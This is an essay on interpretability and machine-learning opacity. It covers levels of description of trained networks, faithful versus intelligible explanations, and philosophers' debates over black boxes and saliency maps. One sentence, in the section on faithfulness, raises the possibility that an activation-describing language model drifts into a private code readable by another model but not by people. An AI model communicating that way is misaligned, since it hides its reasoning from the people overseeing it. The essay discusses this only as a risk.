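# Whether people can understand high-level descriptions of neural networks

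## Describing one neural network at several levels

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A programmer decides what each step of ordinary software does, but an automatic procedure sets a neural network's weights, adjusting them until the outputs come out right on a large set of examples. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain what happens inside these networks, often by replacing the raw numbers with a higher-level description in terms of concepts, steps or goals. Whether such a description is true of the network and whether people can understand it are separate questions, as a small example shows.

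### Weights, layers and training

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum. Many networks also replace negative sums with zero, so that a unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). A network's activation at a layer is the list of numbers that layer produces for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input. Networks for images usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so that a shape produces a similar response wherever it appears. The last layer typically has one number for each possible label, and the label with the largest number is the network's prediction.

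Training starts from random weights. In the handwritten-digit example in the University of Washington's course notes *Neural Networks*, the program processes 200 images, measures how wrong the outputs were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One pass through 54,000 images takes 270 such updates. The designers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, that the designers specify how the program learns to predict but leave the predictions to be learned.

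### One classifier, four descriptions

A network from a 2023 puzzle is small enough to describe from bottom to top. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes training it to sort pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, labelled 0 and 1, by a rule he kept secret. Anyone could download the network and try to work out the rule from its internals. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) did so in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, and Casper then revealed the rule.

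At the lowest level, the network is a list of weights. Two convolutional layers feed a layer of 200 units, which feeds the two outputs. The connections into and out of those 200 units alone account for 80,400 weights. The list and the layout of the layers fully specify the computation, so together they determine the network's output for any picture. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) starts from this general fact about neural networks. But the list doesn't show which weights matter or what they matter for.

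The next level up describes features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated the image that most activates each of the 200 units. They concluded that 48 units respond to something like a handwritten "1", 31 respond to the same image with light and dark reversed, and the remaining 121 do nothing useful. A reader can learn from this description what the layer responds to, but not how the 48 units differ from one another or how the convolutional layers produce the response.

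The procedure comes next. The network compares the picture with one particular handwritten "1" and with its negative; if the picture strongly resembles either, the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. More exactly, let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i in the picture and cᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the template, from 0 to 1. The score is

s = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − ½),

and the output is 0 when s falls in a middle band and 1 when it falls above or below. Of the 60,000 training pictures, about 17,000 lie above the band, 14,000 below and 29,000 inside. That one-line rule agrees with the network on 96.2% of pictures. It mentions no units, and a network with five detectors of each kind could follow it equally well. The cost is the other 3.8%, where the network does something the rule does not predict.

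The highest level is the task, which here is Casper's labelling rule. He took the total pixel-by-pixel difference between each picture and the template, and labelled the picture 1 if the difference was small or large and 0 if it was medium. This rule is nearly the same as the procedure. If every template pixel is pure black or pure white, then |xᵢ − cᵢ| = cᵢ + xᵢ(1 − 2cᵢ), and the total difference is Σcᵢ − 2s, so a small difference is a high score. The task description specifies which answers are correct, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches them or account for the 4.4% of test pictures that the network gets wrong.

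A higher-level description is more abstract. It leaves out detail so that many different low-level states count as the same high-level state. For example, "The picture resembles the 1" covers countless patterns of activity across 48 units. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested whether the network treats those patterns alike. They replaced each unit's activity with that unit's activity on another picture that should be equivalent according to their account, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. This strongly supports their account, though it leaves about 6% of the network's behaviour unexplained. Abstraction can also reveal what different networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on the same kind of arithmetic share one algorithm when described abstractly enough, although earlier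 researchers had thought these networks worked differently.

### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for sorting descriptions of a system by level comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. His 1982 version has three levels: the problem the system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr used bird flight as an example, and Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, quote his point that "we have to understand aerodynamics" before feathers make sense.

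*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the three levels to language models, and one of its examples needs only the top level. These models learn by predicting the next word or word fragment, so they should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, and the number 30 appears more often in writing. Researchers could predict an effect of this kind from the training objective, without examining the network's internals.

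Still, these levels fit neural networks only loosely. Ku and colleagues put weights and units at the physical level, but the same weights give the same outputs on any computer, apart from rounding, so they seem more like software than like a physical part such as a feather. An earlier scheme of Marr's may suit networks better. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four levels, including one for the mechanisms that an algorithm uses and a separate one for the hardware. Features are also hard to assign to a single level, because a description of a "1" detector covers both a step in a procedure and where in the network that step happens.

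The middle level, the algorithm, poses a more serious problem. A programmer normally has an algorithm in mind before writing code for it. Training has no such step, so the network may not contain a tidy algorithm to find. For his second puzzle, Casper trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to label pairs of numbers by a rule that combined several conditions. In the second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, the same two researchers explained the mechanism but argued that the network had not learned the rule and that nobody could feasibly recover it from the weights. Casper concluded that the network mostly labelled each pair by interpolating from nearby examples. The rule was therefore a poor description of what the network computed, even though Casper had written it himself.

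It is safer to define a level of description as a choice of which parts and quantities of a system to mention, from single weights up to the overall task. There may be more than three levels, and some may contain nothing to describe.

### Faithful and intelligible

A description is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not anyone can follow it. It is intelligible if a person can use it to reason about the network and predict its behavior. The literature often draws a related contrast between faithfulness and plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the danger that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but still miss the computations that produced the output.

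The full list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful description of it, but for most networks people can't understand that list. The same is true of a complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this record the "straightforward explanation" and observes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. Such a record is always available but is rarely a good explanation.

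Some networks have readable weights, though. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two single-layer digit classifiers with 7,840 connection weights each, trained with different measures of error. Their accuracies are 92.50% and 92.49%, but when the weights are plotted as images, only one classifier's look like digits. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, a network that plays the video game Breakout. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote its weights number by number, with no training, and only 815 of the 20,486 are non-zero. Two language models independently translated the network into ordinary code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

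Trained networks were harder to understand from their weights. Goworek and colleagues plotted the first-layer weights of trained game-playing networks as heat maps, which let a person see where things sit on the board, but not what the player's actions do. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write its own analysis programs. It solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. Most of those failures also depended on how a network behaved on data that Astra never received, so learned weights are probably not the only difficulty. Astra is also a machine with analysis tools, so its results don't show whether a person could follow what it found.

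The opposite failure is a description that is easy to follow but wrong. Suppose someone tries Casper's digit classifier only on pictures close to the template and decides that it outputs 1 when the picture shows a "1". That description fits every picture they tried, but the network also outputs 1 for a "0", the picture that lies furthest towards the negative template.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of a network that sorts satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described the network, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photos. It correctly found that a greenish feature favours one output, which stands for trees, but it named that output "frog". Although this was a single run without tools, it shows that a language model can interpret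 individual weights correctly and still misdescribe the network as a whole.

A readable description can still be unfaithful, so a check on faithfulness has to involve the network itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a check by Adebayo and co-authors, which scrambles the network's weights and tests whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it was never about that network. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that a language model trained to describe activations could drift into a private code that a second model can decode accurately but people cannot understand.

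In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed simulatability as a test of intelligibility. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. This suggests that, given the input and the weights, they should be able to work through every calculation in reasonable time. The digit classifier fails this test, since at ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 28 eight-hour days to work through its last two layers alone for a single picture. Lipton stressed that simpler kinds of model can also fail, because a linear formula with enough terms, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

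One objection, raised in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, is that someone could study the weight matrices for hours and, after forgetting the exact numbers, have no idea why the network makes the decisions it does. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) instead ask that a person be able to predict how a change to the input would change the output. For example, a model might judge whether a review is positive by adding up a weight for each of thousands of words. A person can look up one word's weight and see what deleting that word would do, even though they couldn't do the whole sum in their head.

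Weld and Bansal also define simulatability more simply, as whether a person can easily predict the output for a given input. To measure this for a description at any level, researchers can give people the description, show them new inputs, and count how often they predict the model's output. This test also shows the tension Weld and Bansal see between concise explanations and accurate ones. A reader who applied the template rule perfectly would match the digit classifier 96.2% of the time. Readers judging resemblance by eye would presumably do worse, and their score would depend on who they were and what they already knew.

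### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A person can understand a model well and still be misled by it about the world. Lipton discusses a model that estimated a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, as do Weld and Bansal. Its designers built it so that doctors could see how much each factor contributed, and one chart showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The chart described the model correctly, but relying on it to treat patients would have been dangerous. Asthma patients in the data had done better because they received prompt and aggressive treatment, and a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have withheld that treatment.

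Beisbart and Räz discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that scientists can learn about melanoma from a network whose workings they hardly know, provided they have good evidence connecting the model to the disease. She calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty. She compares the network to a program that computes factorials. If a user knows what the program computes but not how, the program is an implementation black box, and the user loses little by not knowing more. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even when a model predicts reliably and a description is faithful to the model, the description can be false of the phenomenon. Evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon has to come from elsewhere, such as carefully chosen data or independent theory.

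Three questions remain about the network itself. The first is whether any high-level description is true of it in a sense strict enough to test. One such sense is causal abstraction, which requires that matching interventions on the description and on the network have matching effects. The second is whether people can understand such a description, if there is one, well enough to predict what the network will do. The third is in what sense the network is a black box even at its highest level if nobody has a true description or an intelligible one, and people know only its inputs and outputs.

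## What it means for a model to be a black box at its highest level

People call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. The term covers very different degrees of ignorance, which Sullivan sorts by level in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She defines an algorithm as a series of steps or rules that carries out an action or solves a problem. In her view, whether scientists can learn from a model they only partly understand depends less on how much of the algorithm is hidden than on how high-level the hidden part is.

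### Two ways to compute a factorial

The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 24. Sullivan borrows two programs for it from a textbook. The recursive program uses the fact that n! = n × (n − 1)!, and keeps replacing a factorial with a smaller one until it reaches 1! = 1:

4! = 4 × 3! = 4 × (3 × 2!) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1!)) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) = 4 × (3 × 2) = 4 × 6 = 24.

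It multiplies nothing on the way down, so the computer has to store a growing chain of unfinished multiplications. The iterative program stores just two changing numbers, a product and a counter, which both start at 1. At each step it multiplies the product by the counter and then adds 1 to the counter, and it stops once the counter passes 4. The pair goes

(1, 1) → (1, 2) → (2, 3) → (6, 4) → (24, 5),

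and the answer is the final product, 24.

Suppose a climate model uses factorials. The modeller calls a ready-made function, gives it 4 and gets 24 back. The function is an implementation black box for the modeller. Sullivan argues that the modeller need not know which program the function uses, or mention that program when explaining why a climate pattern emerged.

Sullivan adds the condition that the inputs and outputs stay the same, which isn't always met. The programming language Python, for example, halts a program by default once about 1,000 function calls are waiting on one another. An ordinary recursive program would therefore fail to compute the factorial of 2,000, while the iterative one would return an answer. The modeller would then have a reason to look inside. Sullivan says the difference also matters to someone who wants to check the calculation partway through. They should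 choose the iterative program, because its two numbers show exactly how far it has got.

Black boxes can also contain other black boxes. Anyone can read the line of the iterative program that multiplies the product by the counter, but the line doesn't show how the computer multiplies. That takes another algorithm, which might rely on repeated addition, and addition takes an algorithm for combining binary digits. Sullivan notes that engineers build software in layers like this so that each engineer can work on one part without knowing how the other parts work. Almost everyone who uses a program therefore relies on black boxes several layers deep, usually without harm.

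### Schelling's rule and Schelling's boards

Her second example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked whether individual preferences could segregate a neighbourhood without institutional racism. In his model, two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for residents of two races, and the empty squares stand for vacant houses. Each resident wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest vacant house. A resident with eight neighbours therefore stays if three are of their own kind and moves if only two are. The moves continue until everyone stays put. The board ends up segregated even though every resident would accept being in the minority.

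A person who knows this rule may not know what language the program is written in, or whether there is a program at all rather than coins on a board. They also don't know which resident will move next, and if the program picks at random, nobody could predict the exact final pattern. Sullivan argues that none of this matters to the explanation, which depends on the overall pattern and not on where "coin-267" went.

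Someone who has never heard the rule sees only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. Sullivan calls this the highest level of implementation black box, where "only the inputs and outputs are known", and she finds it hard to see how such a model could explain segregation or anything else.

She presents this as a strong intuition, but there are reasons for it. A different program, in which a housing authority assigns each race to its own districts, would also turn mixed boards into segregated ones. Someone who knew only that mixed boards become segregated could not tell which program they had, and Schelling was asking about exactly the difference between the two. They also could not tell what would happen under other conditions. If the residents didn't care who their neighbours were, nobody would move and the board would stay mixed. This follows directly from the rule, but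 not from any number of before-and-after boards. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from theories of scientific explanation. On mechanistic theories, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they act on one another, which a record of inputs and outputs doesn't do.

Knowing the rule shows only how segregation could arise. Whether it arose that way in real cities is a question of link uncertainty.

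Sullivan adds that a sealed box that computes factorials is a black box at the highest level for someone who doesn't know what factorials are. If the person already knows, she says, the same box is a simple implementation black box, which is compatible with understanding.

This seems right, but it combines knowing what factorials are with knowing that this box computes them. Suppose the box has no label and returns 1, 2 and 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Those are the first three factorials, but each is also the smallest number divisible by every whole number up to the input. The two functions first differ at the input 4, where the factorial is 24 and the other function gives 12. The climate modeller never faces this problem, because the function comes with a name and documentation. Somebody with an unlabelled box has to infer the function from a finite set of examples, which always fits more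 than one function. Background knowledge about a function helps only if there is also evidence that the box computes it.

### Dependence on the person and the question

If the same box can be a highest-level black box for one person and not for another, then whether it is one depends on the person as well as the model. Epistemic opacity, a broader notion from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, also depends on the person. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. He considers most computer simulations essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex for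 any person or group to examine every step.

He thinks this situation began in the 1940s, when computers started to automate the work between a theory and its application. The general idea is older. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of "sympathy", which was long the name for a supposed mechanism in nature and in the mind. People could see where the process started and ended but not the process itself.

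Humphreys sets a much stricter standard than Sullivan. One of his main examples is the agent-based simulation, in which large-scale patterns appear only when many individual agents follow their rules. Schelling's model is one such simulation. On a big enough board, a person who knows the 30% rule still can't follow all the moves. If those moves are relevant, the process is opaque to that person in Humphreys's sense, though it isn't a black box at the highest level in Sullivan's. The two verdicts are compatible because relevance depends on the purpose. The individual moves matter for checking that the program followed the rule, but not for seeing how mild preferences can segregate a neighbourhood. Humphreys accepts that relevance can vary in this way, and says that one reader of a proof may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include.

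Someone can also have a record of every step and still miss the top level. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Likewise, the 30% rule does not appear in a complete log of the moves on Schelling's board, and a reader might never work it out. In a related criticism of Humphreys, Creel argues that speed is not the real obstacle, because people can read a program's logs after it has finished. But reading the logs of a long enough program would take more than a lifetime, and a reader who got to the end might still not understand how the steps together produced the result.

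Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers use "opacity" for a property of AI systems and others for the situation of the people dealing with them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations at all. Sullivan's condition is clearly about what people know, but the model can still limit what there is to know. If no description of a model's behaviour were shorter than a full table of its inputs and outputs, no background knowledge could help people understand it in the way that knowing about factorials helps them understand the factorial box.

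The question matters as much as the person asking it. Someone who wants to know how a climate model's code works needs the very details that someone studying the climate can ignore. According to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik goes further and holds that whether a machine learning model counts as a black box depends partly on whether the person is asking a where, how, what or why question about it. Sullivan's worry applies to people who want an explanation, but even the highest-level black box can be good enough for some other purposes. For example, a person who wants to bet on whether the next board will come out segregated needs only a record of the previous ones.

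### Goals and methods

Shech and Tamir (2023) argue in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* that the word "implementation" covers two kinds of detail. Some details of a model matter no more than the colour of the ink on a map, which they call implementation irrelevance. Others are like the map's topology, meaning which places connect to which, and for these they propose a separate category, functionally approximate irrelevance. As Sullivan reads them, details in this second category do make a difference to the thing under study, but in various contexts people can understand it without knowing them.

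Replacing a recursive factorial program with an iterative one doesn't change the function it computes, so both return 24 for 4!. A program that used Stirling's formula, which approximates n! as √(2πn)(n/e)ⁿ, would compute a slightly different function. It gives about 23.5 for 4!, which is 2% too low, and its error for 100! is less than 0.1%. That might be fine for a physics calculation with large numbers, but not for counting the ways to seat four guests. The template rule for Casper's digit classifier was also an approximation of this kind.

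Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), replies that there is no real difference in kind here. She imagines a program that draws a map of New York's subway. The program fails if its map doesn't connect the stations as the subway does, so getting the topology right is part of its goal. Its method includes how it computes the topology and whether it draws the result or writes it in mathematical notation. Sullivan says that people must know an algorithm's general goal to understand anything with it, but that the method can often stay hidden.

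Sullivan also denies that any detail is irrelevant in itself. Even the programming language, which seems as irrelevant as ink colour, matters to someone studying how models behave in use, because some languages protect against certain faults while a program runs. In her view, a detail that matters to the target can't be irrelevant to understanding it. She traces the disagreement to what each side thinks people are trying to understand. Shech and Tamir suggest that machine learning models help people understand relationships between features in the data. Sullivan accepts this for some contexts but thinks scientists usually want to use those relationships to explain something outside the model.

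I think most readers would agree that Sullivan has the stronger argument about relevance, but Stirling's formula suggests that the distinction is still useful. Two exact programs are interchangeable for anyone who needs only the outputs, as long as both finish. An approximation needs to be checked for each new use, because an error that is harmless in one calculation may be serious in another.

The line between goal and method also depends on the level of description. Sullivan herself says that the distinction "is not so simple", because the goal of a lower-level algorithm becomes part of the method of a higher one. In the climate example, the modeller runs the model to explain a climate pattern, and part of the method is to compute factorials. The method for that is to multiply a product by a counter, the method for multiplying may be to add repeatedly, and the method for adding is to combine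 binary digits. Each step between the first and the last is both a method for the step before it and a goal for the step after it. Someone therefore has to choose a level before anyone can follow the advice to know the goal and ignore the method.

Schelling's model is a harder problem for Sullivan's account. If the algorithm's goal is to turn mixed boards into segregated ones, then a person who sees only the boards already knows it. That person would meet the standard for understanding in Sullivan's reply, yet she uses them as an example of someone who understands almost nothing. Her account works better if the goal is to give every resident enough neighbours of their own kind, since the observer doesn't know that. Schelling was asking about preferences, which favours this description of the goal, but nothing in the program makes it the correct one.

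A model can have two goals at the same level. Sullivan's example is a neural network with the same flaw as the pneumonia model that Lipton discusses. The network met its technical goal of accurate prediction but failed at its other goal of helping researchers plan treatment. Someone who knew only the technical goal could easily have misused the network.

Elsewhere Sullivan asks for something more specific than a goal. She writes that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on for its decisions, and above all how well outside evidence supports them. This fits the Schelling case better, because the observer of the boards has a fair idea of what the model produces but doesn't know that the result depends on the mix of neighbours around each resident.

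### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel instead divides the subject by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Even the people who built a system can lack it. In genetic programming, for instance, a computer repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate programs and keeps the ones that perform best, and the engineers may know what class of algorithm was selected without knowing the algorithm itself. Programmers of climate models can lack it too, because they add patches that make the code run but have no basis in theory, and these may change the algorithm that the model actually follows.

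Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, compared the results of the same calculation in two standard software packages. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed, although everyone knew what the packages were supposed to calculate. The last kind, run transparency, is knowing what happened in one particular run of the program, including the hardware and data it used. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could detect this by studying only the algorithm and the code.

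Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Her categories apply to the people in Sullivan's examples as follows.

| Person | Knows the task? | Functional | Structural | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate modeller who calls a factorial function | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User of the same function who has never heard of factorials | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
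| Someone who knows Schelling's rule but has not seen the code | Yes | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Someone who has also studied the code but not a particular run | Yes | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Someone who sees only the boards | In part | Fails | Fails | Fails, apart from the starting board |

Schelling himself, moving coins by hand, had all three.

The first two people get the same results on all of Creel's tests, but only the second faces a black box at the highest level. They differ in their knowledge of the task, which none of her categories covers. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's level of representation and algorithm, and run transparency to his hardware level. She has no counterpart to his top level, which describes the problem the system solves. That is the only level the modeller needs in the factorial example.

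For Schelling's boards, the observer needs functional transparency rather than a rough knowledge of the task, because the question is about the process that segregates the board. A lack of functional transparency therefore makes a model a black box at its highest level only when the person needs the algorithm to answer their question and has no other way to find out what the outputs depend on.

Creel's boundaries also depend on the level of description. If "multiply the whole numbers from 1 to n" counts as an algorithm, then the recursive and iterative programs are two ways of coding it, and a person who can't tell which is running lacks only structural and run transparency. If the algorithm includes the order of the steps and what the computer has to store, the programs implement different algorithms, and the same person also lacks functional transparency.

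## Whether trained neural networks are black boxes at their highest level

A model is a black box at its highest level when people know only its inputs and outputs. Sullivan argues that trained neural networks aren't black boxes in this sense, even though nobody chose their weights and their makers often can't explain their answers. In her view, modellers know enough about trained networks to learn from them, and are usually limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is meant to help explain. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree. Justin (2024) reviews the exchange in *Deep Learning in Science* and sides mostly with Räz and Beisbart.

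### What modellers know about a trained network

Sullivan's main example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai built to predict disease from medical records. They trained it on more than 700,000 patients and analysed its predictions for 76,214 of them, covering 78 conditions from severe diabetes to schizophrenia. The network raised predictive accuracy by 15%. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

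Sullivan thinks this remark understates what modellers know. Besides designing the network and its training procedure, they decide how to convert the records into numbers. They rely on the general assumption that a model which fits enough training examples will also fit new ones, and they take steps to make it hold. For example, they use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the final weights depend less on quirks of the data. After training, they measure the network's accuracy on examples they kept out of training.

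All of this is knowledge of how the network came about. To find out what it relies on, modellers use indirect tests such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. A map might show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, or that it identifies tanks by the time of day. Sullivan accepts that such maps are approximations that leave many details hidden, but she thinks they give people enough high-level knowledge to start learning about the world from the model.

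The same kind of network, trained in the same way, can either memorise its training data or pick up a general pattern, so knowing the training procedure is not enough to tell which it has done. Räz and Beisbart cite a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and co-authors randomly shuffled the labels in standard image datasets and trained networks on the result. The networks still did well on the training images, which they could only have done by memorising them.

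Fresh test images can tell the two apart, because the networks that had memorised their training data failed on them. This supports Sullivan's view, which counts validation as part of what modellers know. But a good test score doesn't show which pattern the network learned. A network that detects snow rather than wolves will still score well if the wolves in the test images also stand in snow.

### Three equally opaque models

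Sullivan argues that opacity is not the main obstacle by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque. She argues that they give different amounts of understanding, and that only link uncertainty can explain the difference.

The melanoma classifier provides the most understanding. It was trained on images of moles and melanomas, and it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous, and they decide on biopsies partly by looking. A network that sorts moles by appearance is therefore using relevant information, and any new visual pattern it finds is worth investigating. The classifier was trained mainly on white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan thinks this limits what people can understand with it but doesn't prevent understanding altogether.

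Deep Patient is an intermediate case. Its designers used medical knowledge to choose which diseases to include, and left out HIV because it depends so much on behaviour. Yet the network was poor at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the frequency of tests did not distinguish diabetic patients from others. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Researchers can use the network to find correlations to examine in clinical trials or long-term studies, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient fell ill.

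The worst case is a network that classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs. Wang and Kosinski built it using pictures of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan replies that many of the features the network tracked, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, were cultural and unrelated to prenatal hormones. The study also treated orientation as binary and fixed, and other research counts against the theory.

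This comparison is good evidence that links matter, which Räz and Beisbart accept. It can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three cases are equally opaque. Testing the effect of opacity would require models with the same data and purpose that differ in how easy they are to read.

The pneumonia study comes close to that. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, recounts that a neural network predicted most accurately which patients would die, but that researchers found the error about asthma in a rule-based model trained on the same data. They inferred that the network had probably learned the same error and decided not to use it. As far as Sullivan knows, nobody applied explanation methods to the network itself.

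The flaw was in the link, because the data could guide admissions only if patients likely to survive in hospital were also likely to survive at home. Sullivan says that an especially astute observer might have seen the danger in that assumption without any model, but in practice it took a model that people could read. In the case of the photographs, according to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, another of Sullivan's papers, saliency maps revealed how heavily the network relied on make-up and hair style. In both cases people found the problem with the link by looking at how a model worked, so opacity can do harm by hiding link uncertainty even if link uncertainty is the deeper problem.

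### A function that nobody can state

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison between a network and a factorial routine. The routine is a harmless black box because its user knows exactly which function it computes. They use the standard task of reading handwritten digits to argue that nobody has comparable knowledge of a trained network.

Each picture in that task is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, there are

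2^(28 × 28) = 2^784 ≈ 10^236

possible pictures. Let f be the correct classifier, the function that gives each picture the label a competent reader would give it. People have an explicit record of f only for the labelled examples, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They can't complete the record by going through the remaining pictures. Most of those are meaningless speckle, but the ones that do show digits are still far too numerous to check, and there is probably no easy way to say which ones they are.

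More than one function fits the labelled examples, as was also true of the unlabelled factorial box. With ten possible labels, 10^(2^784 − 70,000) classifiers agree with 70,000 distinct labelled pictures, although almost all of these classifiers would be absurd and training doesn't pick among them at random.

The weights completely determine the network's function, f̂, but it is too complex for anyone to state in a form that people can reason with. Researchers sometimes can't anticipate how the label will change when they alter a picture slightly. Räz and Beisbart think it is little help to know that f̂ approximates f, since nobody can state f either. They contrast the network with Schelling's model, whose rule Schelling chose and could tell a simple story about. The network's rule comes from training, and the modellers then have to find out what it is. In Creel's terms, the network lacks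 functional transparency.

Sullivan has a reasonable answer to part of this. People know f in a practical sense, since anyone who can read digits can label any picture they are shown. In her reply to Shech and Tamir, Sullivan requires only that people know a model's general goal, and "read handwritten digits" seems to be such a goal. Knowing that goal is enough for a post office that only needs to sort mail.

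Users of a trained network still know much less about its outputs than users of a factorial routine do. Anyone who knows what factorials are can work out every output of a correct routine. If a network reads digits with 99% accuracy, its users can expect about 100 mistakes in 10,000 pictures, but they don't know which pictures it will get wrong, or what it will do with a smudge or a letter. The harmless black box in Justin's review is a downloaded function whose documentation states exactly what it returns. Trained networks come with no such documentation, although researchers have written it for a few small ones by recovering their algorithms.

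The digit network is still not a black box at its highest level in Sullivan's strict sense, because its users know its goal, its error rate and something about what it responds to. But her definition covers only the extreme case, so a network can fall outside it even when people understand little about it.

### How much a saliency map shows

Sullivan relies on saliency maps to do much of the remaining work, so it matters what they measure. Let g(x) be the network's score for some label on a picture x. In its basic form, a saliency map gives each pixel i the value ∂g/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. If δᵢ is a small change to pixel i, then

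g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Σ δᵢ ∂g/∂xᵢ.

Räz and Beisbart point out that this description is local, since it covers only one picture and its near neighbours, and linear, since it replaces the network with a weighted sum. Two pictures that look alike to a person may have quite different maps.

Casper's digit classifier, which outputs 1 when a picture's score s for resemblance to a template is unusually high or low, shows how this can mislead. Suppose that a network followed this rule exactly and gave the output 1 a score of (s − m)², where m is the middle of the range in between. If cᵢ is the brightness of the template at pixel i, the saliency map is

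2(s − m)(cᵢ − ½).

For a picture that looks like the template, the map shows that brightening the template's white pixels favours the output 1, and for a picture that looks like the template's negative, it shows the reverse. For a picture with s = m, the map is blank. Although each map is correct for its own picture, none of them shows the rule.

A researcher could collect many maps and try to infer the rule from them. That would work in this example because the rule is simple. Räz and Beisbart argue that a highly non-linear network could require an unmanageable number of maps. The method also assumes that each map is reliable, and they cite Adebayo et al. (2018), which casts doubt on this.

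Adebayo and co-authors proposed two randomisation tests for saliency methods. One replaces the network's learned weights with random weights. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so that the pictures have no real connection to their labels. A method fails if its maps hardly change, and some widely used methods failed. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* mentions another weakness, which is that a network can have the same saliency map for several labels. A map like that can't explain why the network chose one label over another.

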